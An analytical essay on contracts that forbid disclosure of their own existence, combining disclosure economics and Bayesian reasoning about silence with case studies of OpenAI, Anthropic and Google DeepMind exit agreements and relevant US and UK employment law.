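# Contracts that forbid disclosure of their own existence, and how outsiders detect them

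## How a secrecy clause hides itself, and what silence tells an outsider

A self-concealing restriction is a duty of silence that also forbids the person under it to reveal that it exists. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and even acknowledging the agreement broke it, according to a 2024 report by Kelsey Piper of Vox that the news site Futurism quotes. Such restrictions are based on two ordinary kinds of contract term. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids passing on specified information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids criticising someone, even on the basis of public information. Either becomes self-concealing when it is covered by an existence gag, a clause or order that hides the restriction. Existence gags also occur in legal settlements and confidential arbitration. The FBI can attach one to a demand for customer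 records, and English courts have issued injunctions that the press could not mention.

Someone whose contract forbids disclosing its existence looks the same to regulators, journalists and job applicants as someone with nothing to say. How much this misleads them depends on what the restriction hides and how people who are free to speak behave.

### Four things a restriction can hide

| What the restriction hides | What the bound person can still say |
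|---|---|
| The underlying facts, such as a trade secret or an accident | "I signed an NDA and can't discuss that." |
| The terms of the agreement, such as the sum paid | "We settled, and I can't tell you for how much." |
| The other party's identity | "I have a client I can't name." |
| The agreement's existence | Nothing that would set her apart from a person with no agreement |

In the first three rows, the bound person can still warn an outsider to disregard her silence. In the last row she cannot, so an outsider may misread it. Suppose 100 people have left a company, 60 of them promised not to criticise it, and half of each group has a serious criticism. If every critic who is free to speak does so, the public hears 20 critics. An outsider who has never heard of the promise concludes that only 20 of the 100 had a serious criticism. An outsider who knows that 60 people are bound looks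 only at the other 40, finds 20 critics among them, and correctly concludes that half of the leavers had one.

This second outsider can correct the total without the wording of the promise or a list of signers, but she needs the list to judge an individual. Without it, she knows only that 30 of the 80 silent people have a criticism, not which 30.

People do make this correction once they know of a restriction. When a group of OpenAI whistleblowers went public in June 2024 with few specific charges, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted one possible reason, which was that agreements with the company forbade employees to say more. A month earlier, before Vox's report, few readers would have known to consider that.

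Hiding only a contract's terms can do some of the same damage. An outsider may know that departing employees sign an NDA but not that it includes a promise never to criticise their employer. She will then discount their silence about trade secrets but still take their silence about everything else as a sign that they have nothing to report. To interpret their silence correctly, she has to know about the specific duty as well as the document.

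### What silence means when everyone can speak

Economists worked out in the early 1980s how a rational listener should treat silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, a buyer can conclude that a seller who says "at least six" has exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he states the true number, a result economists call unravelling.

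Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives what he describes as essentially the same argument for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but falsify none. The salesman can always show everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer valuing the product at least as highly as the full data would. But a buyer with correct expectations cannot overvalue products on average. Since she never undervalues them either, she must be right every time, and the salesman has hidden nothing that matters to her. She assumes that a seller withholds information only when it is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

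The argument applies to former employees in two ways. First, if all of them could speak and every critic did, silence would mean that a person had no criticism worth voicing. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that outsiders could easily read the silence of OpenAI's former staff this way. Second, the argument applies to the restriction itself, because "I am free to speak" is easy to say and makes a person more credible. If everyone who was free to speak said so, the people who stayed silent would be exactly those under a restriction.

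Both conclusions hold only if the listener knows that the silent person could have spoken. Milgrom recognized this limitation. His model assumes that the buyer can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know" and so detect concealment. He suggests, but does not pursue, a different model in which the salesman holds a varying amount of data and nobody can verify how much.

### Dye's correction

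Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold earnings forecasts whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. The unravelling argument predicts that managers would publish such forecasts. One answer is that a manager may not have a forecast. Dye (2015) builds on this model in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, which describes a seller who sometimes has no information and cannot credibly show this. A seller with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for a seller with no information.

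Grossman's apples show how much difference this makes. Suppose that every number from zero to 100 is equally likely, and that a share u of sellers have lost count and cannot prove it. Let t be the number of apples that buyers expect in an unlabelled box. A seller who has counted more than t will label the box, and a seller who has counted fewer will not, so t has to satisfy

t = [50u + (1 − u)(t/100)(t/2)] / [u + (1 − u)(t/100)]

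The top line adds the average box of a seller who lost count (50 apples) to the average box of a seller who is hiding a low number (t/2), each weighted by how common it is. The bottom line is the total share of unlabelled boxes. When u = 0, the only solution is t = 0, which is Grossman's result. If one seller in ten has lost count, t rises to about 24, and every seller with fewer than 24 apples gains by saying nothing. If six in ten have lost count, t is about 44. So when even a fairly small group of people cannot speak, many others who could speak gain by staying silent.

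*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats Dye's uninformed seller as someone for whom disclosure is infinitely costly, while it is free for everyone else. Only the seller knows this cost, and the seller cannot disclose it separately. If the cost is a legal penalty, the model closely matches a duty of silence with an existence gag.

Their general model allows costs between these extremes. A person speaks when the value of the information, minus the cost of disclosing it, is at least as high as the value listeners put on silence. Contract penalties are large but finite, so under this model a signer with serious enough news may break the contract.

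### How likely is a silent person to be bound?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a number on the ambiguity. Let p be the share of a group who are bound and s the chance that a free person speaks, and assume that bound people never speak. "Speaking" here can mean criticising the company or simply saying "I am under no restriction", as long as s refers to the same act throughout. The silent people are then all of the bound, p, together with the free people who kept quiet, (1 − p)(1 − s). This gives

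P(bound | silent) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

Dye uses the same expression for the chance that a silent seller has no information.

Suppose 60 of 100 people are bound, so p = 0.6. If one free person in ten speaks (s = 0.1), 4 people speak and 96 do not. Of those 96, 60 are bound, which is 62.5%, so an outsider who started at 60% has learned almost nothing. If three free people in four speak (s = 0.75), 30 people speak and 70 do not, and the chance that a silent person is bound rises to 60/70, or about 86%.

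Silence multiplies the outsider's starting odds by 1/(1 − s), which is about 1.1 in the first case and 4 in the second. This factor depends entirely on what free people do, not on the share of people who are bound. Roll calls and warrant canaries are based on this reasoning. A roll call is a public list on which people who are free of a restriction say so. A warrant canary is a regular statement that no secret demand has arrived, which its publisher withdraws when one does.

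Free people have many reasons to stay silent. A former OpenAI employee, commenting on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, listed what in their experience holds back safety criticism of AI companies: ordinary confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over a critic's colleagues and collaborators, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts. The existence gag can also keep a released person quiet. Another commenter had received an email from OpenAI lifting the non-disparagement promise and wanted to say so in public, but noticed that the duty not to acknowledge the promise was still in force, and said nothing until the company gave permission. A release that leaves the existence gag in place therefore does little to raise s.

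The formula also needs a value for p, which an outsider rarely has. Counting the people who speak gives only the product (1 − p)s. If 4 people in 100 speak, perhaps 60 are bound and a tenth of the rest spoke, or nobody is bound and most people did not bother, or 96 are bound and everyone else spoke. The chance that a silent person is bound is 62.5% in the first case, zero in the second and 100% in the third. To choose between them, the outsider needs other evidence about p, such as a copy of the contract that the company gives to everyone who leaves.

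The assumption that bound people never speak matters most when speaking means saying that one is free. A contract might require signers to deny that it exists. One commenter on the LessWrong post, who was not a lawyer, thought that private contracts can require speech but did not know whether a court would uphold a requirement to say something false. Suppose that one bound person in five makes a false denial, with p = 0.6 and s = 0.75 as before. The share of silent people who are bound falls only from 86% to 83%. But of 100 people, 42 now say that they are free, and 12 of them are lying. A few false denials therefore weaken the evidence from denials much more than the evidence from silence.

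### Why a clause with no legal force can still silence people

Courts will not uphold every secrecy clause. A void term has no legal effect from the start; the usual example is a contract to commit a crime. If a term is unenforceable, the parties may still honour it, but a court will not order them to keep it or to pay damages for breaking it. Either defect can affect one clause and leave the rest of the contract in force.

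A commenter in the forum thread *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees* gave two general reasons why an exit agreement like OpenAI's might be unenforceable. Contract law does not generally allow one side to surprise the other with terms, and it does not allow one side to add terms without promising something in return. The commenter had not seen the contracts or researched California law, so these general principles do not establish whether the actual agreements are enforceable.

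A legal defect helps only people who know about it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from noncompetes, clauses that forbid workers to join a competitor after leaving. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that workers mostly believe courts will enforce a noncompete, including their own, even where the law clearly makes it unenforceable. This belief probably leads them to pass up better jobs, and it makes them think their employer is more likely to sue. When Prescott and Starr told employees in an experiment whether their own noncompete was enforceable, the employees changed their beliefs and what they said they would do, but they still seemed to consider an unenforceable noncompete when thinking about a new job.

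In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2024) randomly varied about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters on short-term contracts, changing the wage, whether the offer contained a noncompete, how prominent it was and how long it lasted. Removing the clause raised moves between competing employers by 30 to 57%. Many workers seemed unaware of the clause until the firm wrote to them after the job had ended. The results fit a model in which workers pay little attention to such terms and are unsure whether anyone will enforce them. The experiment compares having a clause with having none, so it does not isolate the effect of an unenforceable one, but it suggests that a reminder letter can produce much of a clause's effect.

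Speaking out is different from changing jobs, and the evidence on how secrecy clauses affect it is mostly testimony. One signer of the OpenAI agreement, commenting on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, had since learned from legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. The signer did not recall ever weighing the financial penalties and had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. Even so, signing "probably had some effect", because the signer wanted to be known for keeping agreements so that AI companies would continue sharing confidential information, a motive that a court ruling would not remove.

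A mistaken belief about a contract can also prevent its own correction. In a passage quoted in a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, Prescott and Starr observe that employees who think their noncompete is binding look less for work at competitors, and so lose a chance to learn the law from them. An existence gag probably makes this worse, because a signer who obeys it cannot discuss the clause with former colleagues or ask in public whether it is enforceable. For an outsider using the formula, p is therefore the share of people who act as though they are bound, and a judgment that voids the clause lowers p only as those people learn of it.

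## OpenAI's exit agreements

People leaving OpenAI had a strong reason to act as though they were bound, because much of their pay depended on signing. Vox, which published the company's exit documents on 22 May 2024, reported that OpenAI employees often get most of their expected compensation as equity, a financial stake in the company. Equity normally "vests", or becomes the employee's own, in stages as she stays at the company. Under the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a holding company for OpenAI's staff equity, a quarter of a grant vested by default on its first anniversary and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three years. Startup employees tend to think of vested equity as their property, like salary already paid.

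The same agreement gave a departing member 60 days to sign a general release. If she did not, the company would cancel all her units, including the vested ones. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over anything that has already happened, and the agreement similarly described a release of claims about matters up to the day of departure. But the release also had to be in "form and substance acceptable to the Company", and employees saw what OpenAI considered acceptable only when they resigned.

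The leaked *General Release* that OpenAI (2024) offered to departing employees has 25 numbered clauses, many of which release legal claims. In clause 14, the employee also promises not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and not to interfere with its relationships with employees, suppliers and investors. Neither promise has an end date. Clause 10 makes the terms confidential. In return, under clause 1, the employee keeps equity units that had already vested. If she breaks the contract, OpenAI can claim damages, its legal costs and the equity. The offer lapsed after seven days, although the equity agreement allowed 60.

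### The threat, the leak and the apology

OpenAI pressured people who hesitated to sign. When one employee asked for another week to review the documents, a company representative said OpenAI required the signature within seven days. Another employee wanted two more weeks and was told that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". One man declined to sign the first version and consulted a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him that he might not be able to sell them.

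The two threats had nearly the same effect on an employee. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises, and the equity agreement let the company decide who could take part. OpenAI could therefore stop someone from selling her units without taking them away.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He risked losing equity that TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* values at about $2 million and the blog post *OpenAI Exodus* puts at 85% of his family's net worth. He was still under an ordinary NDA, but because he had never accepted the release, its confidentiality clause did not stop him from explaining what he had turned down. Several other former employees later reported that they had not signed or were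 not subject to the agreement, so Mowshowitz (2024) overstates the case in *OpenAI Fallout* by writing that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. Kokotajlo stood out because he publicly confirmed how much he was giving up.

The wider story came out after Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, resigned in May 2024 and outsiders wondered why former staff said so little. On 17 May, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that the exit agreement, which Piper had seen, forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects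 reality."

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that the company had never clawed any back, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. The documents Vox published four days later are compatible with his claim about clawbacks, since a threat can work without being carried out, but they make it harder to believe that he did not know about the provision. Altman had signed the 2023 equity agreement, which contains the cancellation rule, though he may not have read that passage. Jason Kwon, another executive, had signed a letter telling departing employees they had to sign a release to keep their units. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. Yet Mowshowitz points out that Vox had documents with this kind of language from as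 late as 29 April, so OpenAI was apparently still sending them out after Kwon's team had noticed.

On 23 May OpenAI began writing to former employees, promising not to cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also announced that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

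### What the confidentiality clause hides

Piper reported that even acknowledging the NDA violated it, but the wording of clause 10 is narrower. The employee agrees to keep the "terms and monetary settlement amount" of the agreement "completely confidential", and the clause does not mention the agreement's existence.

If a court read the clause literally, a former employee could say, "I signed a release when I left OpenAI, and I can't tell you what is in it." An outsider would then know that a contract might explain her silence. On Piper's reading, the clause would forbid her even to say that the contract exists.

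Even on the literal reading, the employee could not disclose her promise not to criticise OpenAI, because that promise is one of the terms. The duty of secrecy is also a term, so even saying "I signed an NDA on my way out" would reveal part of the contents. Piper's sentence is therefore accurate if "the NDA" means the duty of secrecy rather than the document. The employee could safely reveal only that she had signed something called a general release, and a listener who knew the usual meaning of the phrase would assume she had only promised not to sue.

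A cautious signer would also have doubted that it was safe to rely on the literal reading. Clause 12 lists "contract provisions" among the proprietary information that employees may not disclose. Courts often resolve unclear wording against the party that drafted it, but in clause 22 the parties agree not to read the contract strictly for or against either of them. At least one signer, the former employee who asked OpenAI's permission before mentioning a release, believed that the duty covered even the existence of the promise. That person had worked there in 2017, so the text they signed may have differed from the leaked one.

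Clause 10 allows the employee to tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, partner, parents and children about the agreement, but she is liable if any of them passes the terms on. She may also disclose information about sexual harassment, and clause 5 preserves her right to give information to government agencies. A 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, concerned whether the agreements restricted whistleblowers too much.

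### Releases that left some duties in place

OpenAI sent different releases to different people. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one person quoted a message in which OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". This covered the whole contract, presumably including the confidentiality clause, but it only described the company's intentions. The message to the 2017 employee did release them, but only from the non-disparagement promise and a promise not to solicit, which usually means not recruiting former colleagues or pursuing the company's clients. They were still bound by the duty of confidentiality, which is why they asked for permission.

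Beth Barnes is head of research at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI told her in an informal email that it would release her from the same two promises in the general release, and that it did not intend to enforce similar provisions in other documents she had signed. She was unsure of the email's legal status, because clause 19 requires any amendment to the agreement to be in writing and signed by both parties.

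Mowshowitz thought the messages were not binding, since the former employees had given nothing in return and OpenAI might later change its mind. That may be too pessimistic, because a company can often waive a right without payment, and a court might hold OpenAI to a written assurance on which someone had relied. He also objected that the messages did not mention tender offers, so even if they were binding, a former employee who still held units could fear that OpenAI would exclude her from the next sale. OpenAI told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

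The exception for mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee, left another group bound. Piper, commenting on the forum post, wrote that the exception covered Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI developer founded by former OpenAI staff. Jacob Hilton, a former employee whom OpenAI had recently released, also guessed that it covered the original Anthropic group and perhaps a handful of other senior people. The public would especially want to hear criticism from these people. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees, but outsiders could not tell from this whether any particular person was among them.

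### The roll call

A week after the release messages went out, a LessWrong user called aysja published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The post listed former OpenAI staff in a spreadsheet and invited anyone not bound by a non-disparagement agreement to say so in a comment or email, so that their entry could be updated. People who were bound did not have to do anything. The idea came from warrant canaries, but former staff could make these statements after leaving the company.

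Using an incomplete list of people who had worked at OpenAI, the post estimated that over 500 might have signed. Five of them had publicly reported being released. Because so few had spoken, the silence of anyone else on the list was almost no evidence that they were bound.

The post highlighted former employees who had gone on to influence how governments and independent groups judge AI companies. Its original text, which commenters quote on the LessWrong page, counted at least 12 people in AI policy and six in safety evaluations. Later edits replaced these numbers with "a variety" and removed four of the nine senior people named as examples. Three of the four reported that they had never signed, and the fourth, Barnes, had recently received her release. At least three of the nine examples were therefore wrong, and a list of former employees was a poor substitute for a list of signers. But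 the post did achieve its purpose of prompting those people to say where they stood.

Hilton objected to the post's opening claim that signers could not take any action that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation, which would seem to rule out supporting many kinds of regulation. The claim relied on the non-interference promise in clause 14, which Hilton read as a ban on stealing OpenAI's business relationships with suppliers or investors, for example. The post's author replied that "interference" in contracts typically means anything that disrupts or damages business, but added a note on 1 June acknowledging Hilton's view and offering to update the post. Hilton's reading fits the text better, because the clause protects relationships with listed groups of people. If it banned all harm to the company, the separate promise about disparagement would add very little.

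Hilton also doubted that the agreements had much effect on the work of policy staff and evaluators, because people in those jobs usually avoid attacking individual companies in order to appear impartial, and several such jobs require them to give up equity. Some signers might not even have noticed the non-disparagement clause. Other commenters answered that an evaluator has to be able to criticise a company when the facts call for it, and that the public cannot check whether a hidden promise has affected her judgment. One of them said that an evaluator can declare her shares and let readers allow for them, but the confidentiality clause prevents her from declaring the promise she made in order to keep those shares. I see no way for Hilton's argument to overcome this objection, even if every person on the list behaved impeccably.

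Piper disputed the inference that former employees who stayed silent were still bound. She was confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the promise widely, because about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release all later told her they were free, and they had nothing in common that would explain OpenAI singling them out. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get a message, but OpenAI released them if they asked. Anyone still bound could also have contacted her through an anonymous channel, and nobody had. Hilton added that many people dislike public controversy or do not want to criticise a former employer. For ordinary staff, Piper's private conversations are better evidence than the roll call, but they are less informative about senior people with mutual agreements, whom OpenAI had openly excluded.

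### Would a court enforce the promise?

A lawyer who commented on *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees* thought that people who had not signed the exit agreement could probably keep both their equity and their freedom to speak, while those who had signed "might be screwed". The lawyer was not licensed in California, whose law governs the release.

A contract is binding only if each side gives something in exchange, which lawyers call "consideration". OpenAI offered only the units that had already vested. If these already belonged to the employee, she received nothing new for her promise to stay silent, and the promise is not binding.

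OpenAI could answer that the equity agreement had always made her units conditional on a release, so by letting her keep them the company gave up a power to cancel them. This argument works only if the company was entitled to demand a non-disparagement promise as part of the release. The agreement of Aestas, LLC can be read either way. It calls for a release of claims about the past, which is different from a lifelong promise about future speech, but it also requires the release's "form and substance" to be acceptable to the company. If that phrase allowed OpenAI to add any term it liked, the company could decide how much vested equity was worth, so a court would probably look for some limit.

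A commenter on the 2024 forum thread *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, who was not a lawyer, suggested that a departing employee could use this gap by having her own lawyer draft a plain release of claims and delivering it within the 60 days. She would then have met the condition without promising silence, but OpenAI might reject her version and treat the units as cancelled.

Courts also don't usually ask whether the two sides exchanged things of equal value, so even a small benefit could be enough. OpenAI might point to its own promise to arbitrate disputes. A promise not to disparage the employee would be a better argument, and the lawyer on the forum said this was the way to make such a contract enforceable. The mutual agreements, from which OpenAI declined to release former employees, are therefore probably the most likely to hold.

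Surprise is a stronger argument for people who refused to sign than for people who signed. An employee who read on joining OpenAI that she would one day sign a general release had little reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism, so it is hard to argue that she agreed to one then. But when she left, she had the full text in front of her, and the law generally presumes that people have read what they sign. Mowshowitz spoke to a professional drafter of employment agreements who initially defended OpenAI's conduct as mostly standard and thought that anyone who signs without consulting a lawyer has to accept the result. Yet even this person did not think it fair to turn a "release of claims" into a secret ban on criticism, and considered a seven-day deadline highly unusual, since 21 days would be more typical.

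The deadline matters most to a claim of economic duress. A court can set aside a contract if one side made a wrongful threat that left the other with no reasonable alternative to signing. A signer could point to the millions of dollars at risk, the refusals to give her more time, and the later threat to keep her out of tender offers. OpenAI would reply that it had only described its rights under the equity agreement, and a threat to use a genuine contractual right is usually not wrongful. So this argument, too, depends heavily on whether OpenAI was entitled to demand the promise. The company could also cite Kokotajlo's refusal as evidence that signers had a choice, though few people can risk most of their family's wealth.

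In clause 9 the employee also declares that she is signing without duress. That statement is weak evidence if she made it under the same pressure. Each signer would still have to show that the threat had influenced her, and some could not. Barnes, for example, was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it.

Statutes might help where general contract law does not. Another commenter on *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* cited a California law that protects employees who disclose conduct they reasonably believe to be unlawful. The law would cover disclosures of harassment, but it might not cover a general warning that OpenAI was developing AI unsafely. The commenter also cited a ruling by the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for workers' collective rights, against exit agreements that bar employees from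 disparaging the company and discussing the agreement's terms. The ruling is based on the right to organise, so it might not apply to a researcher's warnings about AI.

Even a successful challenge might not free a signer completely. Under clause 18, if a court strikes out one provision, the others survive, so she could escape the non-disparagement promise and still have to keep the agreement's terms confidential. Because clause 20 sends disputes to private arbitration, other signers might never learn that she had won.

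## Non-disparagement terms at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The confidentiality requirement in OpenAI's exit agreement covered the agreement's terms but did not mention its existence. Anthropic used at least one agreement that required signers to keep both confidential, and the public learned of it through an argument in an online comment thread.

In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or tell anyone about the promise. He based this on private information and kept the details vague to protect his sources, so readers could not tell whether he meant one person or dozens. He knew of no threat to anyone's vested equity. A current employee replied that their contract contained no such terms, but this was weak evidence against the claim because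 companies usually present them when someone leaves.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered from a new account. According to a note on the LessWrong page *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed the answer as the company's official position. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements by default, and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied these terms to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed them was "free to state that fact", and that the company regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

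Anthropic began removing the terms two weeks after Piper's report on OpenAI. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, reports that Anthropic backed off only after the public criticism of OpenAI. The dates fit that account, but Anthropic had already started before Habryka wrote. It had not announced the change, so former employees could not have known about it.

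Habryka objected that the word "unclear" looked like a lie, because the agreements he knew of plainly forbade mentioning the non-disparagement promise. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, confirmed that his own agreement was explicit and published its wording in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. Both sides had promised to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential, along with the circumstances in which his engagement ended. Nanda guessed that McCandlish did not know about the clause. He also doubted that he was the person Habryka had in mind, which suggests that Anthropic had made such an offer to at least two people.

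When Habryka asked for a plain confirmation, Anthropic did not give one. It said it was "not claiming" that it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, but that everyone could now talk about having signed one, regardless of any earlier secrecy clause. It added that it would continue to honour "all of Anthropic's non-disparagement and non-disclosure obligations", for example under mutual agreements.

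Read literally, this reservation covers the company's promises but not those of the former employees. Nanda's agreement was mutual, so Anthropic had also promised not to disparage him and to keep the agreement secret. A company can waive a former employee's promises to it, but it needs his consent to be released from its promises to him. Anthropic therefore could not have published a list of people with agreements like Nanda's unless they consented, and outsiders had to wait for signers to come forward. OpenAI's exception for mutual agreements was harsher because it left the employees bound. Still, Anthropic never said outright that people with mutual agreements were free to criticise it.

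After the thread began, Nanda asked Anthropic to release him, and it freed him from both promises. He then reported that he had nothing very disparaging to say and was broadly a fan of the company. His main criticism was that it seemed willing to advance AI capabilities without clearly explaining its reasons in public. His undisclosed opinion was mild, but until he could mention the agreement, readers had no reason to treat his praise of Anthropic more cautiously than anyone else's.

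### The boilerplate defence

Some commenters thought critics were reading too much into ordinary paperwork. One startup founder had received two severance templates, one from an investor and one from a law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. The founder said that an employer often cannot give its reasons for dismissing someone without creating legal risk or exposing facts about colleagues, so it pays the person not to publish a one-sided account. Keeping the terms secret stops the next person from demanding the same sum, the founder added, and anyone who objects can decline, usually losing only some weeks' or months' pay they had not yet earned.

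The founder's evidence supports only part of this defence. The law firm's template covers the "terms and contents" of the agreement and the negotiations, but not the agreement's existence. An American labour case discussed below shows that other employers also forbid disclosing that a severance agreement exists, so Anthropic's lawyers probably did not invent their clause. But the founder's reasons do not justify such a clause, because a former employee who said "they paid me not to complain about being fired" would reveal neither the sum nor her side of the story. Another commenter proposed a contract that would allow such a statement and let the person criticise the company years later on the basis of public information.

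The defence is stronger on fairness. Nanda received a cash payment and had no equity to lose. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes for him. Nanda did not contest the concealed promise, though in hindsight he thought he had undervalued his ability to speak freely. These facts make his agreement much harder to attack than OpenAI's. Anthropic gave him new money and made a matching promise, and he described no threats, so a court would probably have rejected any argument based on missing consideration or duress, and he would probably still have been bound without the release.

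### Google DeepMind's London contracts

On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some London employees of Google DeepMind have contracts forbidding them to criticise Google, even after they leave. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) says the Post had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who feared retaliation and stayed anonymous. The dispute had grown after Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind research engineer, told the BBC that she opposed Google's military work.

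Google responded that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new hires. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a spokesperson who said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". The older contracts still contain the clause. Staff have asked Google to remove it, and one argued that if Google cannot enforce the clause, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

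None of this coverage describes an existence gag. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) notes that many employees accepted the clause as a condition of getting the job, whereas people at OpenAI encountered theirs when they were leaving. Dozens of DeepMind employees also joined a group to discuss the clause, and some openly compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. The group is only weak evidence against an existence gag, because employees who must hide a contract from outsiders may still be free to discuss it with each other. But without any report of such a gag, "little known" describes the clause more accurately than "self-concealing".

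Former DeepMind staff were therefore apparently free to tell outsiders about the clause, unless a general duty of confidentiality covered the contract itself. Now that Google has changed its terms, outsiders need to know when someone joined before they can interpret that person's silence.

### McLaren Macomb

Severance terms like Anthropic's may be illegal in the United States under *McLaren Macomb*, a 2023 National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) ruling on severance agreements that a hospital offered to furloughed staff. American law gives employees, unionized or not, a right to act together to improve their pay and conditions. The Board held that an employer violates this right merely by offering a severance agreement with overbroad non-disparagement and confidentiality terms. Thompson Coburn's *Employer-Friendly NLRB Change Seemingly on the Horizon* (2026) explains that this holds whether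 or not the employee signs the agreement or the employer enforces it. According to Axley's *Will the New NLRB Sever from Severance Agreement Precedents on Gag Clauses?*, the Board was concerned that such terms could discourage workers from discussing wages, reporting violations or cooperating with the Board.

The Board has since applied the ruling to a contract that forbade disclosure of its own existence. Prime Communications, a Texas company, had used a severance agreement that barred the employee from disclosing "the existence of this Agreement or its terms" to anyone except a spouse, tax adviser or lawyer. In April 2026 the Board unanimously found the agreement's secrecy and non-disparagement terms unlawful, according to a summary by the NLRB (2026). One individual had filed the charge, and the case made the wording public, so a single signer can expose a clause that others are still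 obeying.

But *McLaren Macomb* does not protect many of the people outsiders would most like to hear from. It excludes independent contractors and supervisors, and a senior researcher who directs a team may count as a supervisor. Nanda's agreement called him a consultant and cited British employment law, so he probably could not have relied on the decision. American employees who were not supervisors and received Anthropic's default severance terms had a better case, depending on the wording. If the Board made a company withdraw a clause entirely, that clause could no longer block a researcher's warnings about AI, even if the right does not cover those warnings.

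The ruling may not last. The Board's acting general counsel withdrew the official guidance on it in February 2025, although an administrative judge still applied the ruling in May 2026, as Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) reports. In the Prime Communications case, two of the three Board members followed it only as existing precedent and were open to reconsidering it. By tradition the Board needs three votes to overturn a significant precedent, and Republicans gained a third seat in August 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The law firm Benesch reports that the new general counsel, Crystal Carey, argued later that month for overruling *McLaren Macomb*, as her office had already done in a dispute involving a company called Valley Radiology. The Board had apparently not overruled it by late October, since Valley Radiology is not among the recent decisions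 on the NLRB's *Board Decisions* page.

If the Board does overrule it, the older approach may return. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*, a judge applying that approach first found the hospital's terms lawful because the agreements were voluntary, were offered only to departing workers and did not affect benefits they had already earned. Anthropic's severance terms would probably pass that test, but OpenAI's might still fail because the company threatened vested equity.

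### Section 43J

DeepMind's London staff have to rely on British law. Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a term in an agreement between a worker and her employer is void to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. She must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a kind of wrongdoing listed in the Act, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. The law makes it fairly easy to report this to her employer or a designated regulator. The conditions for going to the press are stricter: she usually needs a further reason, such as a reasonable fear of retaliation or having already reported the matter to her employer, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances.

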